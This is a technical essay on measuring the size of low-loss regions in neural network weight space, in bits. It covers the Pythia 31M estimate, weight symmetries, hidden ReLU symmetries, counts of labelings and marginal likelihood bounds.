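3.6 × 10⁸ × log₂ 10 ≈ 3.6 × 10⁸ × 3.32 ≈ 1.2 × 10⁹ bits

1.2 × 10⁹ bits / 30,494,720 weights ≈ 39 bits per weight

*Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) gives the model's size as 30.5 million weights. EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, lists one version of the model at 55.7 million parameters, which would give about 21 bits per parameter. The extra 25.2 million equals six tables of 2,048 × 2,048 entries, and the model has six layers. The smaller Pythia 14M, also with six layers, has the same excess. These entries are almost certainly the fixed masks that prevent each layer from using later text. Training never changes them, so 30.5 million is the right count.

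The published weights use 16 bits each, so an exact copy of the model takes 488 million bits. This is well under half the bits the estimate assigns to landing anywhere near the model.

Part of the explanation is probably that the estimate is too high. The 20 passages used to compare behaviour leave room for error. Pythia 31M's input table has a row of 256 weights for each of the 50,304 tokens in its vocabulary, but the passages contain only 10,926 tokens in total, so at least 39,378 rows are never used. The 10.1 million weights in those rows, a third of the model, could take any values without affecting the measured divergence.

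Those weights should contribute zero bits. If they do, the other 20.4 million account for the whole total, at about 59 bits each. It seems more likely that the method attributes some bits to the unused weights. Moving in a random direction changes used and unused weights together and reaches the boundary as soon as the used ones have moved too far. A good preconditioner would reduce this error but is not guaranteed to remove it.

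The other part of the explanation is how far the trained weights lie from the centre of the initialization distribution. Under a bell curve, the density at z standard deviations from the centre is lower than at the centre by a factor of exp(z²/2), or about 0.72z² bits. A weight that has to stay three standard deviations out adds 6.5 bits for its position, and one at seven adds 35, on top of the bits for the precision it needs. With a wider initial spread, distant weights would need fewer bits for position and precision would need more, even if the trained network were the same.

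If the target is any language model with about the same loss, 1.2 billion bits is only an upper bound, because the estimate leaves out the network's symmetric copies, other equivalent weight settings that can't be reached in a straight line, and different functions that predict text equally well. Comparing networks on only 20 passages, however, lowers the estimate, because a network could match Pythia on those passages and do worse on others.

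### Counting memory states

Weight space is finite on a real computer because each weight occupies a fixed number of bits in memory. N weights of b bits each have 2ᵇᴺ possible memory states, and one measure counts them all equally. The smallest possible target is a single state, so no target can exceed bN bits. Even an exact weight setting therefore has a finite number of bits, although its probability is zero under a continuous distribution. For Pythia 31M, the maximum is 488 million bits with 16-bit weights and 976 million with 32-bit weights.

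In this count, intervals of equal length can contain different numbers of values. Computers usually store weights in floating-point format, a binary version of scientific notation with a sign, an exponent and a fraction. The standard 16-bit format has 1,024 values from 1/2 up to 1, another 1,024 from 1 up to 2, and another 1,024 from 2 up to 4. Each doubling contains the same number of values, so the measure is roughly uniform in the logarithm of a weight's magnitude.

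The bit count for a weight far from zero depends heavily on how we measure the target. Suppose the initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.02. Under the initialization distribution, keeping a trained weight within 1% of 0.01 takes about 8 bits, while keeping it within 1% of 0.2, ten standard deviations from zero, takes about 76. If we instead count the 65,536 states of a 16-bit weight, 26 fall in the first interval and 32 in the second, so both take about 11 bits.

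Counting states makes the result depend on the number format. A 32-bit weight has 13 more fraction bits and 3 more exponent bits than a 16-bit weight. The extra fraction bits subdivide the target and the whole space equally, so they cancel out. The extra exponent bits mostly add extremely large and extremely small numbers, so a 1% interval around 0.2 becomes a smaller share of the whole, and specifying it takes 14 bits instead of 11. If every weight in Pythia 31M had to stay within such an interval, switching from 16-bit to 32-bit weights would add about 91 million bits to the total without changing what the network does.

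Random memory contents are also an odd substitute for an untrained network. About half of all 32-bit states represent numbers with a magnitude of at least 1, many of them dozens of orders of magnitude above 1, and nobody starts training from weights like these.

The question of format doesn't arise for networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. Suppose a unit with three such weights outputs the sign of its weighted sum, and the correct label for both (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1) is +. Of the eight weight settings, two get both labels right, four get one right and two get neither right. Only a quarter of the settings fit the data, so fitting it takes 2 of the 3 bits that specify the weights.

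Listing every setting soon becomes impossible as networks grow. Mele, Menichetti and colleagues (2024), in *Density of states in neural networks*, note that a network with 100 binary weights has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ settings, and that checking one every nanosecond would take more than 10¹³ years. They instead estimate how many settings produce each number of errors, using the Wang–Landau algorithm. The algorithm moves through weight space by flipping weights at random, updating its estimates as it goes and making moves to the more common error counts less likely. Once it visits all error counts about equally often, the estimates give the relative number of settings at each one. A network with N binary weights has 2ᴺ settings in total, so a search that covers every error count also gives absolute numbers.

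Unlike a local volume, such a count covers every network anywhere in weight space that fits the data. The number of bits is N minus the base-2 logarithm of the number of settings with no errors.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, applied a parallel version of the algorithm to image classifiers with between 75,958 and 151,862 two-valued weights. The longest run took 645 hours. To make the calculation feasible, they restricted it to networks with at most five training errors and to a narrow range of accuracy on new images. Their results therefore give the relative numbers of networks at different accuracies, but not the share of all 2ᴺ weight settings that these networks make up, which is needed to calculate the number of bits. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, used methods from molecular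 simulation to estimate how the volume of weight space varies with the loss, and their results have the same limitation.

Researchers can study the whole range of losses in very small networks with continuous weights. *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network* (2025) examines networks that learn XOR, a function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. With one hidden unit, no weight setting reaches zero loss, so the target is empty and the number of bits is infinite under any measure on the weights. With two or more hidden units, many settings reach zero loss, but surprisingly little of weight space has losses just above the lowest levels or between the other common levels.

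## What changes when networks that differ only by a symmetry are counted once?

Scherlis and Belrose estimated 1.2 billion bits for the neighbourhood of a single weight setting of Pythia 31M. Swapping two of the model's hidden units gives an equivalent setting that is usually far outside that neighbourhood, but a target in the quotient space includes all such settings. We can calculate how much this lowers the number of bits for permutations, because there are finitely many. Rescaling is continuous, which makes size harder to define.

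### Permutations

The n hidden units of a layer can be ordered in n! ways. Reordering them only shuffles the coordinates of weight space, so every region keeps its volume. Every region also keeps its probability under the initialization distribution if the weights of all units in the layer are initialized in the same way.

We can build the quotient by keeping a single ordering of each network. With two hidden units, we could keep only the settings in which w₁ is no larger than w₂. This discards half of weight space and half of any target that contains both orderings, so the target's share stays the same. Larger networks work the same way. Zhao and colleagues recount Hecht-Nielsen's 1990 proof that weight space contains a minimal search set, in which no two settings are symmetric copies of each other. The set of all low-loss networks contains every ordering, so counting reordered copies once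 doesn't change its number of bits.

The number does change if the target is the neighbourhood of one setting of the weights. Including the other orderings of a layer's n units multiplies the target's size by at most n!, which lowers the number by at most log₂(n!) bits. This limit is 1 bit for a layer of two units and 3,875 bits for a layer of 512. The reduction is smaller if some copies overlap, as when two units have identical weights and swapping them produces no new copy. If the 512 units are tanh units, including the sign-flipped copies lowers the number by up to one more bit per unit, for a total of up to 4,387.

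These savings are small compared with the number of weights. Two neighbouring layers of 512 units have 262,144 weights between them, so a saving of 3,875 bits is about 0.015 bits per weight. The saving per weight is even smaller in wider networks, because the number of weights grows with n², while log₂(n!) grows only slightly faster than n.

Pythia 31M represents each token as a vector of 256 numbers, and each of its six layers has a block of 1,024 hidden units. (These widths reproduce the model's total of 30,494,720 weights exactly.) It has three kinds of permutation:

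- Reordering the hidden units saves up to 8,769 bits per layer, or 52,614 in total.
- Reordering the attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, saves about 15 bits per layer with eight heads per layer, or 92 in total.
- Reordering the 256 coordinates of the token vectors saves up to 1,684 bits. This happens only once, because every layer has to use the same order.

The total is about 54,400 bits, less than 0.005% of the estimate. It would lower the exponent in "one in 10 to the power of 360 million" by about 16,000, far less than the estimate's likely error.

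The correction cancels when comparing two networks with the same architecture, because both have the same number of orderings, unless one has many more overlapping copies than the other. Without this cancellation, a correction of this size could matter, since the gap of 10,000 orders of magnitude that Huang and colleagues found between normal and poisoned networks of the same architecture is only about 33,000 bits.

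### Rescaling a network with two weights

The simplest network with a rescaling symmetry has one input, one hidden unit and no activation function:

f(x) = awx

The network's function depends only on the product p = aw. Multiplying w by any nonzero number c and dividing a by c leaves p unchanged. If p isn't zero, the orbit is the curve aw = p, a hyperbola with two branches. The zero function has three orbits: the two axes, each without the origin, and the origin itself.

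Suppose the target is every setting with p within 0.01 of 1. Like the target for a single ReLU unit, it has infinite area, because it extends without end along the hyperbola.

Restricting both weights to a finite range gives an answer, but the answer depends on the range. The target takes 11.1 bits if both weights lie between −10 and 10, and 16.7 bits if they lie between −100 and 100.

Now suppose each weight has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density of p is then K₀(|p|)/π, where K₀ is a modified Bessel function that rises to infinity as p approaches zero. The probability that p lies within 0.01 of 1 is about 0.0027, or 8.5 bits. The probability that it lies within 0.01 of 0 is about 0.036, or 4.8 bits. The product is often close to zero because only one of the weights has to be small.

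Pushing this distribution forward to the quotient leaves both numbers unchanged, as it would for any distribution. But someone who regards p as the real parameter might put a standard normal distribution on p directly. The target around 1 then takes 7.7 bits and the target around 0 takes 7.0. This makes p only 1.6 times as likely to land near 0 as near 1, compared with about 14 times under normal weights.

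Searching in straight lines from a single setting, as Scherlis and Belrose do, would miss most of the hyperbola. Starting from a = w = 1 with the same tolerance, the search finds a region whose negative log probability is about 11.1 bits, compared with 8.5 bits for the whole target. Of the 2.6-bit difference, 1 bit comes from missing the branch where both weights are negative, and 1.6 bits come from missing the rest of the branch that contains the starting point. Unlike the permutation saving, which is at most log₂(n!), this saving has no fixed ceiling, and it rises to 5.9 bits if the tolerance is 0.0001 instead of 0.01.

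Language models have a larger version of the same symmetry. An attention head compares tokens using two matrices, called query and key. In the standard design, only the product of the two affects the result. Zhao and colleagues explain that one can therefore multiply one matrix by any invertible matrix and compensate in the other. The head's value and output matrices have the same freedom.

For Pythia 31M, with eight heads of width 32 in each layer, this gives at most about 98,000 independent directions in which the weights can move without changing the function. That is 0.3% of the model's dimensions. Even if merging the orbits saved 100 bits per direction, the total saving would be under 10 million bits, less than 1% of the estimate.

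### Why the quotient has no natural volume

Permutations preserve Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two weight settings. We can therefore define the distance between two orbits as the shortest distance between their members, and use that distance to define volume.

This fails for rescaling. The settings (w, a) = (1, 1) and (1, 1.01) are 0.01 apart. Multiplying w by 10 and dividing a by 10 in both gives (10, 0.1) and (10, 0.101), which compute the same two functions but are 0.001 apart. Larger factors bring them closer. The same happens with p = 1 and p = 1,000, because both hyperbolas approach the same axis. The shortest distance between any two of these curves is therefore zero.

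Volume looks more promising than distance in this network because rescaling stretches w by the same factor that it shrinks a, which preserves area. Dividing out the rescaling direction in a uniform way leaves ordinary length along p. But the line of possible p values is infinitely long, so a target's length still can't be expressed as a fraction of the total. Rescaling also preserves volume only when a unit has as many incoming as outgoing weights. If a unit has ten incoming weights and one outgoing, doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing one multiplies volume by 2⁹ = 512.

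Another option is to choose one representative from each orbit and measure distances between representatives. We could choose the setting with w = 1, so that a equals p, or a balanced setting, in which a and w have the same magnitude, √|p|. Dong and Cheng's proposal to define the complexity of an orbit as the lowest complexity of any setting on it supports the balanced choice. If complexity is a² + w², the balanced setting achieves the minimum, 2|p|.

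Both choices seem reasonable, but they disagree about the relative sizes of the two targets:

| Measure of size | p within 0.01 of 1 | p within 0.01 of 0 | Extra bits for the target around 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal on each weight | 8.54 bits | 4.78 bits | 3.76 |
| Standard normal on p | 7.69 bits | 6.97 bits | 0.72 |
| Length along settings with w = 1 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Length along balanced settings | 0.014 | 0.283 | 4.32 |

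The last two rows give lengths because the total length is infinite in both cases. We can still compare the two targets. They are the same size if w = 1, but the target around 0 is 20 times as large as the other if the settings are balanced.

Dong and Cheng measure distance using the network's outputs, so they don't need to choose representatives. The distance between two nearby settings is the root mean square difference between their outputs on the training examples. Rescaling doesn't change the outputs, so it doesn't change this distance. In the two-weight network, the distance is the change in p multiplied by the root mean square of the training inputs.

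They call this metric canonical, but it depends on the training data. Suppose a network computes q₁x₁ + q₂x₂, and the training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 10). A change in q₂ is then ten times as long as the same change in q₁. If we remove the second example, changes in q₂ have length zero, even though they change the function on other inputs.

This can happen when there are too few examples. A network with one hidden layer of m units and d inputs has m(d + 1) weights, and removing one rescaling direction per unit leaves md dimensions. The outputs on n examples can change in at most n independent ways. Dong and Cheng restrict their metric to weight settings at which every direction except rescaling affects the training outputs, but no setting meets that condition if n is less than md. This rules out many of the overparameterized networks that motivate their work, which have more weights than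 examples.

### Distances and curvature after removing symmetries

An earlier group chose a normalization and used it to study trained image classifiers. Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Networks on Toroids*, compared pairs of networks in three steps:

1. Divide each hidden unit's incoming weights by their overall length and multiply its outgoing weights by the same number, starting from the first layer.
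2. Scale the final layer to a fixed length. This preserves the classifier's answers, because the answer is whichever output is largest.
3. Reorder the hidden units of one network, layer by layer, to match those of the other as closely as possible.

After the first two steps, each hidden unit's incoming weights are a point on a sphere, and the final layer is a point on another sphere. Spheres have finite area, so a target would occupy a definite fraction of this space, which could be expressed in bits. Measuring by area would still differ from measuring by the probability of normally distributed weights, because multiplying the outgoing weights by random lengths keeps those weights from being uniformly spread over the spheres. Pittorino and colleagues used the space to measure distances and paths, not volumes, and noted that other normalizations would also be reasonable.

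They trained three architectures with three methods: ordinary stochastic gradient descent, a variant designed to find flatter solutions, and a method that starts from a bad initialization and produces networks that generalize poorly. A solution is flat if random noise in the weights adds little training error. With the symmetries removed, flatter solutions were consistently closer to each other than sharper ones. Removing the symmetries also lowered the training error along the direct path between two networks, mainly because of the reordering.

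However, removing symmetries did not merge all the solutions into one simple region. For VGG16, the largest of the three architectures, the training error on the direct path between two networks rose to around 20%, even for the flattest solutions. When Pittorino and colleagues retrained the network at the path's midpoint and bent the path once to pass through it, the error stayed below 0.1%.

A local estimate of volume that searches in straight lines from one solution would therefore probably miss the other, even after alignment. The evidence is limited, because the experiments used five pairs of networks for each comparison and the matching algorithm isn't guaranteed to find the best alignment, which might lower the error on the direct path.

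Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, defines flatness as the sum of the loss's curvature in every direction of the quotient space, so despite the name, a larger value means a more sharply curved loss. For a network that fits its training data perfectly under squared-error loss, this sum equals the squared length of the gradient of the network's output, averaged over the training examples.

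The definition of quotient flatness requires a metric, which Miyagawa's theory lets the reader choose, and the choice can determine the result. Suppose we use Dong and Cheng's output distance. Near a perfect fit, Miyagawa's loss is exactly half the square of that distance, so the curvature is 1 in every direction and the flatness equals the number of dimensions of the quotient space. That number is the same for every network of a given architecture that fits the data perfectly and meets Dong and Cheng's condition, so quotient flatness with this metric cannot distinguish between these networks.

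For any fixed metric, Miyagawa proves an upper bound of 2B/η on a flatness measure of certain solutions, where B is the number of examples in a batch and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The bound applies if one step of a simplified version of stochastic gradient descent on the quotient doesn't, on average, increase the squared size of a small displacement from the solution. The measure is larger for more sharply curved solutions, so smaller batches and larger steps rule out more of them.

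Miyagawa checked the bound on a network with 10 hidden units, 4 inputs and 25 training examples. Of 27 combinations of batch size and learning rate, 11 met the stability condition, and all 11 satisfied the bound. Since the bound is a theorem, this mostly confirms the calculations. A separate run with 40 hidden units is more informative about training. Its quotient flatness rose as the training loss fell, meaning that the loss became more sharply curved. This would make the low-loss region around the network smaller in the chosen metric.

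Merging permutations also gives the quotient space edges. If we keep only the settings with w₁ no larger than w₂, the line w₁ = w₂ becomes a boundary, where the usual calculus of smooth spaces does not apply. Miyagawa's theory excludes such points and leaves extending it to them as an open problem. These points affect curvature calculations but not volumes, because they have probability zero under a continuous distribution.

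### Hidden symmetries

Even when rescaled and reordered copies are counted once, different orbits can compute the same function. In the network with two ReLU units, rescaling preserves the products p₁ = a₁w₁ and p₂ = a₂w₂, but when w₁ and w₂ have the same sign, the function depends only on p₁ + p₂. This happens in half of all random draws if the initial weights are equally likely to be positive or negative.

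Removing the known symmetries doesn't always make volumes finite. Suppose the target is a slope within 0.01 of 1 for positive inputs, computed by two units with positive incoming weights. In the plane of p₁ and p₂, this target is the strip where p₁ + p₂ lies between 0.99 and 1.01. The strip is infinitely long, so its area is infinite, even though the slopes form an interval of length 0.02.

Moving part of the slope from one unit to the other preserves the function only if both units respond to the same inputs. *A Tale of Two Symmetries* distinguishes such local symmetries from global ones, such as permutation and rescaling, which preserve the function at every weight setting.

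Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, use "hidden symmetries" for redundancy beyond permutation and rescaling. They describe four ways in which it arises in deeper networks:

- **A unit never switches on.** Units after the first hidden layer receive only zero or positive inputs from the layer before. If all of a unit's incoming weights and its bias are negative, its output is always zero, and small changes to its weights have no effect. With five incoming weights, random signs produce this case once in 64 draws; with 15, once in 65,536.
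- **Two connected units are never on together.** The weight between them then has no effect. Either the earlier unit sends zero, or the later unit outputs zero whatever it receives.
- **A later layer erases detail from an earlier one.** Weights that affect only the erased detail can change without changing the final output.
- **The signals in a layer fill only part of the available space.** If a layer has three units but its possible outputs all lie in a plane, a unit in the next layer can change how it responds outside that plane without affecting the function.

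Hidden symmetries differ from unit to unit and from one setting to the next, so there is no simple list of transformations for merging equivalent networks. Grigsby and colleagues instead measure the functional dimension, the number of independent ways that small changes to the weights can change the function. They estimate it by calculating how the output on each of many inputs responds to each weight, arranging these rates of change in a matrix, and finding the matrix's rank (the number of independent rows).

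For the network f(x) = awx, the functional dimension is 1 everywhere except the origin, where it is 0 because changing either weight alone leaves the product at zero. For the network with two ReLU units, it is usually 2 if w₁ and w₂ have opposite signs and 1 if they have the same sign. The maximum functional dimension of a ReLU network is the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units, because each hidden unit has one rescaling direction.

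Grigsby and colleagues estimated how often random networks reach this maximum. For each architecture, they drew 5,000 networks with weights from a standard initialization and small random biases. Each network had one output and hidden layers as wide as the input.

| Width | Four layers of weights | Six layers of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

A network of width 5 with four layers of weights has 95 weights and biases and 15 hidden units, so its maximum functional dimension is 80. Three quarters of such random networks appeared to fall short of that maximum. The true share could be smaller, because testing a finite number of inputs can miss some of the ways a function can change. Widening the networks didn't always raise the share that reached the maximum. It fell slightly when Grigsby and colleagues widened only the hidden layers and kept the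 input dimension at 5.

These results show that orbits under permutation and rescaling can be a poor substitute for functions, even in small networks with ordinary initial weights. They don't measure how much hidden redundancy a trained language model has, because they come from untrained networks much smaller than Pythia.

Hidden symmetries are common, but they don't affect every setting. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove that if the input and every hidden layer are at least two wide, there is a region of weight space in which the function determines the weights up to permutation and rescaling. The region has positive volume, so a random draw from a normal distribution has some chance of landing in it. Within the region, orbits and functions correspond one to one. The theorem doesn't cover the network with two ReLU units, because that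 network has only one input.

Grillo and Montúfar show that hidden symmetries can remain even when a network has no unnecessary units. They construct a region of weight space with positive volume in which no smaller version of the architecture could compute the same function, but the weights can still vary continuously without changing it. Pruning a network to its smallest possible size therefore doesn't guarantee that its quotient space has one point per function.

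Other activation functions have different redundancies. Dong and Cheng study networks whose hidden units square their inputs:

f(x) = Σ aᵢ(wᵢ · x)²

With two inputs, two outgoing weights of 1, and incoming weights of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the network computes x₁² + x₂². Incoming weights of (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) give the same function, because rotating both vectors by the same angle doesn't change the sum of squares. Swapping or rescaling the units cannot produce this rotation.

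The function of such a network depends only on a symmetric matrix, and Dong and Cheng use these matrices as coordinates for the quotient space. But merging only permutations and rescalings leaves a quotient with more dimensions than the set of matrices has. With m hidden units and d inputs, where m is no larger than d, the quotient has md dimensions and the set of matrices has only md − m(m − 1)/2. For two units and two inputs, the numbers are 4 and 3. The matrices describe the quotient only if we also merge rotations, and then each matrix corresponds to exactly one function.

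## How small is the target among input-output functions?

Merging all the weight settings that compute the same function leaves one point per function, but it doesn't determine how large a set of functions is. We could give each set of functions the probability that a randomly initialized network computes one of them. The target would then take the same number of bits as in weight space, but people who measure the target among functions usually want a size that depends only on the functions.

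Sets of functions have no useful default size that stays the same when the set is moved, as the volume of a box does in ordinary space. A function on infinitely many inputs has infinitely many outputs that can vary independently, so the space of functions has infinitely many dimensions. A ball of radius 1 in this space has room for infinitely many separate balls of radius 1/4, which would all have the same size. Either the small balls have size zero or the large one has infinite size, so the fraction of the space that a target fills is useless as a measure.

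With yes-or-no outputs, we can pick a function at random by flipping a fair coin for each input. This favours no function, but it gives each single function probability zero. A typical function picked this way also gives unrelated labels to inputs that are almost identical. We need some restriction to get useful numbers, and the simplest is to consider only finitely many inputs.

### Counting every labeling

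CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, so there are 10^50,000 ways to label them. Only one matches the correct labels exactly:

50,000 × log₂ 10 ≈ 166,096 bits

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) uses this number as a baseline. It is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who has the images but no model to predict labels from them. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, the baseline is about 199,000 bits.

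These numbers don't depend on the architecture, or even on the labels. Fitting random labels on CIFAR-10 would also take 166,096 bits. Requiring only 99% accuracy lowers this slightly, to about 160,500 bits, because about 2⁵⁶¹⁹ labelings have at most 500 errors.

The choice of inputs matters more. Requiring correct labels for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images as well adds another 33,219 bits. Without the test images, all networks that fit the training set count as one function, even if their outputs differ on new inputs. Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, constructed 1,000 settings of a network's inner weights that fit the training data equally well. The settings were not just reordered or rescaled copies of each other, and their predictions for a new input could fall into distinct groups.

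Counting every function equally also means that the training labels give no evidence about the test labels. Each labeling of the training images occurs exactly once with every labeling of the test images, so a function picked at random from those that fit all 50,000 training images has a one-in-ten chance of labeling a given test image correctly.

### Counting only the labelings a network can produce

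We could instead leave out labelings that the network cannot produce. Thomas Cover published a formula in 1965 that counts the remaining ones for a threshold unit without a bias. If the unit has d weights, it can label n inputs in

2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)]

ways, where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n−1. The formula requires every set of d inputs to be linearly independent, which in two dimensions means that no two inputs lie on the same line through the origin. For the unit with two weights and three inputs, it gives 2 × (1 + 2) = 6, the six labelings found earlier.

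We can derive the formula by adding one input at a time. Each labeling of the old inputs extends to the new one in at least one way, and in both ways if a boundary that produces it can pass through the new input. Forcing the boundary through a point removes one degree of freedom, so the number of labelings that extend in both ways equals the number of labelings a classifier with one fewer weight can give the old inputs. For example, two inputs in the plane have four labelings, and two of these allow either label for a third input, so three inputs have six labelings.

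With two weights and 1,000 inputs, the unit can produce only 2,000 labelings. Specifying one of them takes about 11 bits, compared with 1,000 bits to specify one of all possible labelings. With 100 weights, it takes about 462 bits. For a fixed number of weights, the share of labelings that the unit can produce falls towards zero as we add inputs. The same holds for a ReLU network of any fixed size, so labeling infinitely many inputs by coin flips would almost never give a function that such a network can compute.

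For a large network and its own training set, however, this restriction may make no difference. A network's VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that it can label in every possible way. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) notes that modern networks typically have a VC dimension much larger than their number of training examples. Earlier experiments showed that image classifiers can fit CIFAR-10 even with randomized labels. If a network can produce nearly every labeling of the training images, the figure is again about 166,000 bits.

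The count has another drawback when we compare architectures. A more flexible network can produce more labelings, so the correct one makes up a smaller share of them, even if random weights are just as likely to produce it.

### Counting functions that differ noticeably

When outputs are continuous, we can count functions only up to some accuracy. The covering number of a set is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the set is within a chosen distance of at least one of them.

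For the functions f(x) = wx, with x and w between 0 and 1, we can measure the distance between two functions by the largest difference in their outputs. At an accuracy of 0.01, the 50 slopes 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, …, 0.99 cover the whole set. The slope 0.25 alone covers a target of slopes between 0.24 and 0.26, so specifying the target takes log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits. This number stays the same if we write the slope as u², because the distance depends only on outputs, whereas the length of an interval of weights can change.

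The answer depends on which functions we allow. Suppose we include every function on the same interval that starts at zero and has a slope between −1 and 1 everywhere. We can approximate any of them to within 0.01 by a zigzag of 100 steps, each going up or down by 0.01. There are 2¹⁰⁰ zigzags, so singling out one function takes up to about 100 bits instead of 5.6.

Covering numbers aren't strictly a measure, because they aren't additive. At an accuracy of 0.01, covering the slopes from 0 to 0.01 takes one function, and so does covering those from 0.01 to 0.02, but a single function can cover both ranges. We also have to choose how to measure the distance between functions, since the largest difference over all inputs can be much greater than the average difference on real data.

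A language model outputs probabilities, so any count of its possible functions needs an accuracy of this kind. Scherlis and Belrose measured a neighbourhood around Pythia 31M with a tolerance of 0.01 nats, which is similar to one element of a cover. But they measured its size as the probability of drawing weights inside it, whereas a covering number counts every element once. They compare such neighbourhoods to Tissot's ellipses, which cartographers use to show how a map projection stretches equal circles on the globe. Similarly, neighbourhoods with the same tolerance around two different functions can occupy very different amounts of weight space.

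### How likely is a random network to fit the labels?

Under the pushforward measure, the size of the target is the probability that random weights produce the training labels, known as the marginal likelihood.

This probability has a convenient form for very wide networks. If the weights are independent, the outputs of an infinitely wide network form a Gaussian process, which means that the outputs on any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. A formula called the kernel gives the correlation between the outputs for each pair of inputs. It depends on the architecture and the spread of the initial weights.

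If the outputs for two inputs have correlation ρ, the probability that both are positive is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). For two similar images whose outputs have a correlation of 0.9, the probability of labelling both + is about 0.43, or 1.2 bits. The probability of labelling the first + and the second − is about 0.07, or 3.8 bits. Counting the four possible labellings equally gives 2 bits in both cases.

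In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez and colleagues checked this approximation on ten MNIST images. They sampled ten million parameter settings for a network with two hidden layers of 784 units, and the labelings appeared about as often as the Gaussian process predicted.

Direct sampling is hopeless for larger datasets, so they estimated the marginal likelihood from the Gaussian process. They used 10,000 images from each of three datasets and merged the ten classes into two. They published the results as bounds on the error for new images, using this inequality:

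−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

Here P is the marginal likelihood, m is the number of training examples, and ε is the average error of random networks that fit them. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set. Solving for P gives the number of bits, and the choice of δ changes that number by only a few bits.

| Training images | Network | Bits to fit the labels | Bound on error | Error after training |
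|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Convolutional | 2,050 | 13.4% | 2.3% |
| MNIST | Fully connected | 2,650 | 16.9% | 3.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional | 2,750 | 17.5% | 7.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected | 3,000 | 18.8% | 7.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 9,550 | 48.5% | 32.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 10,500 | 51.8% | 34.1% |

Counting gives 10,000 bits in every row. At 1 bit per label, the bound on the error is about 50%, no better than guessing. With random weights, the MNIST labels take far fewer bits, but the CIFAR-10 labels take only slightly fewer.

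The last row is above 10,000 bits, which would mean that coin flips are more likely than a random network to produce the correct labels. This is possible because a distribution that makes some labelings more likely than average must make others less likely. But the excess is only 5%, and two ways of approximating the Gaussian calculation differed by up to about 10% on sets of 1,000 images.

Valle-Pérez and colleagues also randomized a growing share of the labels. The marginal likelihood fell by many orders of magnitude, so random weights are far less likely to fit noise than meaningful labels. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* uses the marginal likelihood for a bound of the same kind, but *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) cautions that the best bounds for deep networks have only a limited connection to it. A larger target in this sense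 strengthens one guarantee about new data but doesn't determine how well a network generalizes.

Blier and Ollivier found that all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, in their original ten classes, take at most 89,000 bits, a little over half the counting figure. Their method approximates the distribution of weights that fit the labels and can only overestimate the number of bits. For MNIST, they report upper limits of 22,200 and 24,100 bits.

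Their target is slightly different because their networks output a probability for each class. The marginal likelihood is the chance of getting the correct labels if we draw a random network and then draw each label from its predicted probabilities. A network can contribute to this chance even if its most probable label is sometimes wrong.

Blier and Ollivier reached a much lower figure for CIFAR-10, 45,300 bits, by including training in the calculation. The probability of a set of labels is the probability of the first label, times that of the second given the first, and so on. With random weights, each factor is an average of the networks' predictions, weighted by the probability each network gives the earlier labels. Their method, prequential coding, instead trains a network on the earlier labels and uses its prediction for the next one. In practice, researchers retrain the network only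 after each block of labels.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) treats the prequential total as the information in a dataset relative to a learning algorithm. The total is therefore unsuitable as a measure of the target's size before training, because gradient descent helps produce every prediction after the first few. Part of the total also consists of extra bits needed while the model is still learning. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) estimates the description length of the final model from the area between the learning curve and its eventual level. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) calls the extra bits regret and uses them as a measure of model complexity.

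### The constant function on seven inputs

Image datasets have too many possible labelings to list, but small yes-or-no problems show how unevenly random weights spread over functions. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, proved an exact result for the perceptron (threshold unit).

Suppose a perceptron has no bias and n inputs, each 0 or 1, so there are 2ⁿ input combinations. Let t be the number of combinations for which it outputs 1. By the theorem, every value of t from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1 has probability 2⁻ⁿ if changing the sign of any weight leaves the weight distribution unchanged, as with independent normal weights centred on zero. The value 2ⁿ is impossible because the all-zero combination always gives a sum of zero, which counts as output 0.

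With two weights, we can check the theorem by listing the possible signs. Suppose the second weight is larger in magnitude. If both weights are negative, t = 0. If only the first is positive, the output is 1 only for (1,0), so t = 1. If only the second is positive, the output is 1 for (0,1) and (1,1), so t = 2. If both are positive, t = 3. The four sign patterns are equally likely, so the four values of t are too.

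The general proof also fixes the magnitudes of the weights and varies their signs:

1. Let s be the total magnitude of the positive weights.
2. Each input combination switches on some set of weights. Let U contain the weights that are either positive or switched on, but not both.
3. The weighted sum for that combination equals s minus the total magnitude of U, so the output is 1 exactly when U has a total below s.
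4. Each set of weights occurs as U for exactly one combination. Therefore, t is the number of sets whose total magnitude is below s.
5. Each sign pattern gives a different s, apart from ties that have probability zero. The 2ⁿ sign patterns therefore give 2ⁿ different values of t.

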